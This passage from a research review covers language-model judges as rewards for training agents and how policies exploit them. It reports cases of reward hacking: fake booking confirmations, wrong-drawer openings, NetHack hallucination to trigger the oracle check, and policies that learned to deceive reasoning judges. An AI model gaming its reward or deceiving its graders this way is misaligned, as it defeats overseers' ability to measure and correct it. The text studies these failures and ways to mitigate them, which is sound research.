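*RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of judge sizes for an agent. The agent is a small neural network that moves through a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts such as "Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris". It must collect facts that support a given statement. When it stops, a language model scores the collected facts 1 if they imply the statement, 0.5 if they are only relevant and 0 otherwise. These scores are the rewards for GRPO. The judge scores each attempt separately, so the comparison is not direct evidence about preference labels.

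The researchers trained agents with three judges from Mistral, with 8, 24 and 128 billion parameters. They then tested each agent on 150 questions that require combining several facts. A separate language model answered the questions using the facts the agent had found, and another graded the answers from 0 to 1.

The agent trained with the 24-billion-parameter judge averaged 0.697, compared with 0.677 for an agent rewarded only for reaching the right entity and 0.673 for a conventional search method with no learning. The agent trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge did substantially worse, scoring below the search method. The largest judge improved only marginally on the 24-billion-parameter one.

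With 150 questions, the lead of 0.024 over the search method is fewer than four correct answers, so the exact ranking near the top is uncertain. The weakness of the smallest judge is easier to believe because the training records point to a possible cause. The smallest judge gave the highest rewards but produced the worst agents, while the largest gave the lowest rewards and produced the best. Mikhaylov and colleagues suggest that small judges more often give credit for facts that do not support the statement.

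Such leniency does the most damage when success is rare. With the middle judge, the average reward never rose above 0.2 during training. Suppose 20% of attempts truly succeed, and compare three judges that give a simple pass or fail:

| Judge | True successes passed | Failures passed | Overall accuracy | Share of passes that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | 90% | 31% |
| Lenient | 90% | 30% | 74% | 57% |
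| Strict | 50% | 2% | 88% | 14% |

Most of the attempts that the lenient judge rewards are failures. The strict judge misses half of the successes and is slightly less accurate overall than the good one. But its rewards are much more likely to be correct, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

Comparing attempts might remove some of this leniency. If a judge overrates both attempts in a pair by the same amount, the error cancels out, just as a constant added to every score cancels out in GRPO. The judge would still have to recognise which facts support the statement. The prompt may also have put the small judge at a disadvantage by allowing only a single number as the answer. In experiments on other tasks, judges gave more useful labels when they wrote an analysis first, and a small model may need this more than a large one.

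### Written answers checked against a list

The next results come from training language models on single written answers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents. In each case the judge uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the question, and does not compare two answers directly.

In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter policy using GRPO with three different judges, keeping the questions, criteria and settings the same. The judge read each answer and decided whether it met each criterion, one at a time. The researchers tested the results on ArenaHard, a collection of difficult user requests, and PLawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks.

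| Judge during training | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The smallest judge did as well as the others. The policy trained with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge did not come first on any test, even though the same model graded the tests, which might have given that policy an advantage. During training, Sonnet 4.6 rewarded longer answers, and more of the policy's answers then reached the length limit.

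Large models had done the difficult work before training began. Four of them answered each question, and Qwen3-235B wrote the criteria by comparing a strong answer with one from the policy. The researchers wanted each criterion to contain the knowledge needed to apply it. One example requires an answer to explain that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding. A judge can check for this by reading the answer, but would need to know the chemistry if the criterion only asked for a scientifically accurate explanation.

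Zhang and colleagues measured how well four judges agreed with a fifth on criteria that contained the required knowledge and on criteria that did not. The average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 with the knowledge and 0.61 without it. All four judges agreed less with the fifth when the knowledge was missing, although only 59 criteria lacked it.

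The same work also gives reason not to assume that errors average out, even for large judges. On 100 verdicts checked by people, Qwen3-235B was right 83 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 81 times. Sixteen of Qwen's 17 errors were criteria it wrongly passed, while 18 of Claude's 19 were criteria it wrongly failed. Despite these systematic errors in opposite directions, the two judges trained similarly good policies.

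This may be because each answer's reward combines verdicts on several criteria, so one wrong verdict changes it only a little, and because GRPO cancels any leniency that applies equally to all the answers in a group, whereas RANGER's judge could give only one of three scores. The two studies also conflict less than they appear to, because RANGER's gains levelled off at 24 billion parameters and the smallest judge in QUBRIC had 32 billion. Neither study provides evidence that an 8-billion-parameter judge is enough.

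### Criteria written for a small judge

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and kept it fixed throughout training. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to write criteria that the judge could apply. The same model also served as the policy, and training alternated between the two roles.

The method trains the criteria writer on pairs of answers to the same question, one presumably better than the other. The writer produces several sets of criteria for each pair, and the judge scores both answers with each set. A set that leads to scores of 0.8 and 0.3 earns more reward than one that leads to 0.6 and 0.5, because it separates the answers by 0.5 instead of 0.1. A smaller part of the reward depends on using the correct format. Some pairs match a current answer with one from earlier in training, on the assumption that the policy has since improved.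 The criteria come to include details such as the expected intermediate results of a calculation, which the judge only has to find in the answer.

The resulting policy averaged 69.3% on 12 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. With the same small judge, the average was 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, and 67.5% when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote them before it had learned how. Criteria that suit a small judge can therefore matter more than the size of the model that writes them.

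A weakness of this approach is that newer answers are not always better. If the policy gets worse in some respect, the criteria writer may learn to reward the change. A small judge with good criteria therefore still depends on correctly ordered pairs.

For agents, criteria may be easier or harder to supply than for written answers, depending on the task. A judge can use the same list of criteria throughout training for a robot learning to open one kind of drawer, but may need a new list for every request to a language model agent. The evidence is also harder to find. A criterion such as "the agent confirmed the date before booking" is simple to check in a short answer, but the judge may have to search a log of 30,000 tokens for the relevant step. The written-answer experiments do not test how well small judges find such steps.

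### Teaching a small judge

A developer can also train a small judge to apply criteria, instead of giving it better ones. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a verdict from the same models. In the first, the model writes whether the answer meets the criterion. In the second, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". Neither needs training. The third trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, on verdicts from GPT-4o and leaves the language model unchanged.

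The table shows how well each method reproduced GPT-4o's verdicts on answers to science questions. The measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it doesn't. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores at most 0.5.

| Size of judge | Written verdict | "Yes" and "No" probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
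| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest model with a probe beat the largest model without one. The written verdicts of the three smaller models were no better than those of a judge that always gives the same answer, but their activations evidently contained much of the information needed to judge well. With a probe, increasing the size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the score by only 0.07.

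Fine-tuning the language model to write verdicts gave less consistent results. On a second set of questions with a more uniform list of criteria, fine-tuning raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52% to 90%, slightly above the 89% of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. But it lowered the larger model's accuracy to 85%, and on the science questions the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model reached only 0.708.

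The probe's advantage carried over to reinforcement learning. Training a policy with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe raised its score on the science criteria from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model instead raised it to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

This comparison is between a trained small judge and an untrained larger one, so it shows the effect of training more than that of size. The process also still depends on the large model. The training set for the science probe contained 1,000 questions, with two answers to each and about 7.5 criteria per question, so GPT-4o had to give about 15,000 verdicts. The small judge then does the repetitive work, as DARS's distilled annotator did for household tasks.

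A probe also learns the large model's mistakes. When Xie and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on the second set of questions, people agreed with about 91% of them, weighted by the importance of the criteria. If some of the disputed verdicts follow a pattern, the probe will probably reproduce it. Training a probe requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most hosted models.

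Motif takes the same division of work further by using a tiny network, its reward model, in place of the small judge. A small language model is a better choice when the behaviour is too varied for such a network and there is too much of it for the large judge.

### When a more accurate judge trains a worse policy

Accuracy, which all of these comparisons use to predict how useful a judge will be, can be a very poor guide. Li and colleagues also trained a policy with Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that gives each answer a single number without written criteria. It picked the better answer 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2 and 80.8% on JudgeBench, two standard collections of answer pairs. But the policy trained with it averaged only 59.7% on the 12 tests, the lowest of any method they compared and 9.6 points below the policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge and learned criteria.

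Zhang and colleagues had a similar experience with the same reward model. During training, the policy's answers grew so long that they exceeded the tests' limits, and its score on ArenaHard's hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. A length penalty brought that score back to 71.4, but the creative-writing score still fell from 51.6 to 42.3. Training had produced behaviour that the reward model overrated and that would hardly appear in a fixed test set.

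Accuracy can also mislead without any such exploitation, because a test may contain a different mix of pairs from training. Suppose 80% of a test's pairs are easy and 20% are close. Judge A is right on 98% of the easy pairs and 55% of the close ones, for an overall accuracy of 89%. Judge B is right on 88% and 75%, for an overall accuracy of 85%, so it scores lower on the test even though it is better on close pairs.

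In group-relative training, though, all the attempts come from the same policy on the same task, so most pairs may be close. If all of them are, A is right 55% of the time and B 75%. By the earlier formula, A would then need 25 times as many labels as B to improve the policy as much. A larger model that gains most of its accuracy on easy pairs could therefore improve the policy less per label than a smaller one, despite costing more to run.

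The form of the verdict matters too. In the earlier experiments on medical and scientific questions, the larger judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, but training on the ratings usually produced better models.

The evidence from agents is less discouraging about accuracy. In the experiment with phone agents, the more accurate judges were mostly also more useful, and GPT-5-mini beat GPT-5.2 on both measures.

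## How agents exploit their judges

A test of a judge measures its errors on behaviour collected before training. Reinforcement learning then makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including behaviour it overrates, so an error that is rare in the test set can come to dominate training. Even a test that perfectly matches the untrained agent's behaviour can therefore mislead. This differs from the problem in the LunarLeft experiment, where the test left out the crashes that an untrained lander produces.

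### A judge that is wrong once in a hundred attempts

Suppose an agent books train tickets. Before training, 20% of its attempts succeed and 79% are ordinary failures. In the other 1%, the agent doesn't book a ticket but writes an especially convincing confirmation. The reward learned from the judge's labels is 0 for an ordinary failure, 1 for a real booking and 1.5 for a fake confirmation. The judge is wrong about 1% of attempts, always by overrating them.

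A simple model of training multiplies the share of each behaviour $c$ by $e^{k r_c}$, where $r_c$ is its reward and $k$ measures how strongly training has optimised the policy. It then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1:

$$p_k(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\,e^{k r_c}}{\sum_{c'} p_0(c')\,e^{k r_{c'}}}$$

The formula is exact for a policy that maximizes its reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. A weaker penalty means a larger $k$.

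| $k$ | Real bookings | Ordinary failures | Fake confirmations | Average reward | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.22 | 99% |
| 3 | 70% | 14% | 16% | 0.94 | 84% |
| 6 | 50% | <1% | 50% | 1.24 | 50% |
| 9 | 18% | <1% | 82% | 1.41 | 18% |
| 12 | 5% | <1% | 95% | 1.48 | 5% |

At first, training on this judge more than triples real bookings. Fake bookings then replace real ones, while the average reward keeps rising. The judge stays the same throughout, and only the mix of attempts changes.

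If a fake confirmation had earned exactly 1, real bookings would always have outnumbered fakes by 20 to 1 and levelled off at 95%. The outcome therefore depends on how the judge ranks its mistakes against real successes, which 99% accuracy does not measure. The model also leaves out behaviours that first appear during training, which no earlier test set could contain.

A judge's error rates differ between agents even when none of them has been trained against it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) used expert-labelled runs of web agents to estimate a judge's error rates on all the agents but one, then used those error rates to correct the remaining agent's judged success rate. The corrected success rates were off by up to 9.7 points in one direction and 18.6 in the other.

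### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Some of the clearest evidence from agents comes from *CriticHack* (2026), in which Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses eight video frames to estimate the probability that the robot succeeded. Robometer scores each attempt separately, so the experiment does not test preference labels directly.

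Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the task but pulled open the drawer above. The table gives the percentage-point change in each rate.

| Source of the reward | Successes | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another vision-language reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

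On a physical robot, the untrained policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. The rate was 24.2% for policies trained in simulation with Robometer and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure by the untrained policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. Most failures were attempts that achieved little and were easy to tell from successes, so the overall figure hid the low accuracy on difficult cases.

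The model of training above also explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. When $k$ is small, a behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average across all the policy's attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring attempts with both behaviours, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

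This condition depends only on the untrained policy's behaviour, so it can serve as a check before training. Luo and colleagues used a version of it to predict which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task would go wrong. In the one they predicted, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, while in the other two they disappeared. The check was right in all nine studies where they applied it, although they made two of the predictions after training. Its main limitation is that someone has to think in advance of the kind of failure to check for.

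The researchers also found a fix. After each attempt, the simulator put every object that the instruction did not name back where it started, redrew the frames and sent them to Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer earned little reward. Successes rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.9. Training this way requires a simulator, but the resulting policies also avoided most of the extra errors on the physical robot.

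In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model often classified a robot's task as complete before the robot had finished it. A policy trained only on the model's rewards earned more and more of them without ever completing the task.

### Which mistakes a policy finds

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards for language models. They concluded that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but an error the policy can trigger at will may ruin it. In one experiment they describe, the reward accepted wrong answers that contained a particular keyword. The trained policy got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward.

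A policy can learn to exploit a mistake only if it sometimes produces the behaviour in question. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in one number, which they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of answers with a given flaw, and $f$ is the probability that the judge accepts the flaw. If the policy produces 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time yields about 6.1 undeserved rewards per step. A flaw that appears in 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time yields only about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the judge catches it more often.

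In 12 training runs from the main experiments, which used mathematics problems, the policy exploited a flaw in the judge. The first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, whereas the judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the flaw in only six runs. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Of two closely related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. When the researchers used a rule to block the exploited flaw in two runs, the policy found another within 10 or 20 more steps.

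The small starting model hardly ever produced these flaws on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its training data. Runs without this addition showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results are good evidence about which flaw wins, but not about how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Under the GRPO formula, a rewarded attempt in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one rewarded, but 0.58 if six are. An accepted fake therefore has much more influence when real successes are rare. They are also rare for an agent starting a difficult task, though these experiments did not include such an agent.

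Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) directly measured how a judge's errors differ between a fixed test and training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, again with written answers. GPT-4o-mini checked a model's medical answers against lists of criteria. On the untrained model's answers, it wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria, according to a panel of three stronger models. During training, the researchers looked only at criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as satisfied. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end.

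### The oracle in NetHack

The Motif agents that completed NetHack's oracle task about 30% of the time did so mainly by cheating, but without fooling the judge. The environment declares success when the oracle's symbol appears next to the agent on the map. The real oracle lives deep in the dungeon, yet Klissarov and colleagues found that the agents almost never left the first level. The agents had learned the following routine:

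1. The agent survives for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate.
3. It finds another monster. Normally it would attack, but now it stands beside the monster and does nothing.
4. Because of the hallucination, the monster keeps changing its appearance. A key press can change the appearance without using up a turn, so the agent can wait without being attacked.
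5. Eventually the monster looks like the oracle, and the environment declares the task complete.

Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for this problem, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour lead to cheating when combined. Agents trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick, and agents trained only on the judge's preferences learned to survive for longer. Agents trained on both rewards could survive until a mold appeared, and had a reason to use that skill to hallucinate.

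The agent fooled the environment's own check for whether it had found the oracle. The judge had no role in that check and had only compared messages from recorded games. Still, its preferences may have helped with more than survival. The messages with the highest learned rewards include prompts about whether to eat a corpse, which could have made the second step easier to discover, though the researchers did not test this.

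A better judge may even have made the cheating more reliable. Agents trained with labels from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 completed the oracle task much more consistently than those trained with labels from the 7- or 13-billion-parameter versions. At least with the largest judge, agents that completed the task mostly did so by hallucinating.

Then the researchers reworded the judge's prompt. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked about each message's "obvious effect" and told the judge to comment on its uncertainty, but kept the same goals. Agents trained on the new labels went down through the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The two prompts had given similar results on the game-score task, so testing them there would not have revealed the difference. It is also not clear from the wording which prompt would lead to cheating.

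Even with the original prompt, some agents found the oracle when success counted only if they were not hallucinating. The judge's reward was therefore also useful for the intended task once the environment stopped rewarding the shortcut.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better judges prevent exploitation. They trained language models to write single answers, so their evidence is not about agent trajectories. Their gold standard was a large model, gpt-oss-120b. They fine-tuned smaller models to reproduce its scores, used these as judges in training, and then scored the resulting policies with gpt-oss-120b.

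Training ended in severe reward hacking when the judge gave a score without reasoning first. This happened with all four judge sizes (1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and all three starting policies. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge while their scores from the gold standard fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores generally peaked higher and began to fall later.

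Penalizing drift from the starting model did not prevent the decline. The researchers tried four penalty strengths with the largest of these judges, and all of them ended in similar hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had also found no measurable benefit from such a penalty. Giving the largest judge criteria written by the gold standard did not solve the problem, and switching from scores to comparisons did not either. A non-reasoning judge that agreed with the gold standard on 90% of pairs still produced a policy with severe hacking.

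Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do much better. Policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge kept improving according to the gold standard. Agreement on a fixed test set would not have predicted this, since that judge agreed with the gold standard slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning one did (0.86 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect).

The researchers read the answers of one of the strongest of these policies and found that it had learned to deceive the judge instead of doing what the user asked. The same answers deceived the gold standard and a different model that graded a public benchmark. Changing the gold standard's instructions to target the deception did not stop it. Reasoning therefore changed which mistakes the policy exploited and made them harder to detect with another language model.

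### Fresh labels on current behaviour

Labelling the policy's recent attempts corrects a reward model that has become outdated. LAPP's robots learned some skills much better from recent labels than from labels spread over all of training. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a web agent, WebRL, that updates its reward model in a similar way. But neither example isolates the effect on exploitation.

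New labels from the same judge only reinforce its systematic errors, such as a preference for fake confirmations, so a person or another model has to detect the pattern.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this step for language models that give counselling or write fiction. Periodically, one language model reads recent attempts and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model appears to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every new attempt. This let training continue longer before quality declined, including in conversations with several turns, which are closer to agent behaviour than single answers are but do not involve robots or tools.

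### Stopping early

When true performance rises before it falls, training can stop near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment. The peak is hard to find in practice because the judge's score keeps rising after true performance starts to fall.

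In the medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, performance on an independent test peaked at step 200. By step 450, the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the criteria, let it write answers, and measured how probable it would find the same answers without the criteria:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, criteria})\right]$$

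The logarithms are averages per token. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four main training runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of when the policy scored highest with the panel of stronger models. The method has not had a comparable test on agents, and it requires written criteria and a policy that works in text.

Early stopping also depends on there being a good moment to stop. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased with the policy's distance from its starting point at every checkpoint. Less training would have led to fewer of these failures, but also fewer successes.

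### A stronger judge for a sample

A stronger judge can check a small random sample while a cheaper one labels everything. If 5% of trajectories contain an exploit that the stronger judge can recognise, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one; if 1% do, the sample needs to be about 300 for the same chance. The sample should come from the current policy and cover the whole range of tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes agents that improve their own prompts, reports that a judge agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

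The panel in the medical experiment played this role, checking answers to 300 questions every 25 steps. It clearly detected the exploitation, but the researchers used its verdicts only for measurement, not for training. When they trained another policy with a stronger judge throughout, exploitation showed no upward trend, although the panel still rejected 15–21% of the newly credited criteria.

A stronger judge may have the same blind spots, as Liu and colleagues' gold standard did. A person, or a judge that receives different evidence, is a more independent check. ZeroGUI, which trains agents to operate a screen, accepts a success only when repeated queries to the judge all agree. This greatly reduces false successes, according to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, but repeated queries cannot catch a mistake that the judge makes every time. The survey describes keeping judges reliable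 during long training as an open problem.

### Combining the judge with a checkable outcome

For many agents, a program can check part of the result, such as whether a booking exists or a drawer's position in a simulator. In the drawer experiments, training with the simulator's record raised successes without a clear increase in wrong drawers. For phone agents, training with a hand-written checker produced a better policy than training with any of the language-model judges. Both results compare a check with a judge, so they do not show how well the two work together.

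How to combine a check with a judge depends on what the check verifies. If it only confirms that a ticket exists, the system can reject every attempt without a ticket, then have the judge compare the rest on price or convenience. A fake confirmation would get no reward, however convincing it was. If the system added the two rewards instead, a high enough score from the judge could outweigh the failed check.

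The oracle case shows the risk of relying too much on this, because there the check itself failed. A filter that rejected every attempt without the oracle's symbol would have accepted the hallucinating agent's attempts. A judge that read a record of the whole run might have caught the exploit, but Motif's judge compared only single messages. Training the same agent with a judge, with a check and with both, and counting the exploits in each case, would show how much protection the combination gives.
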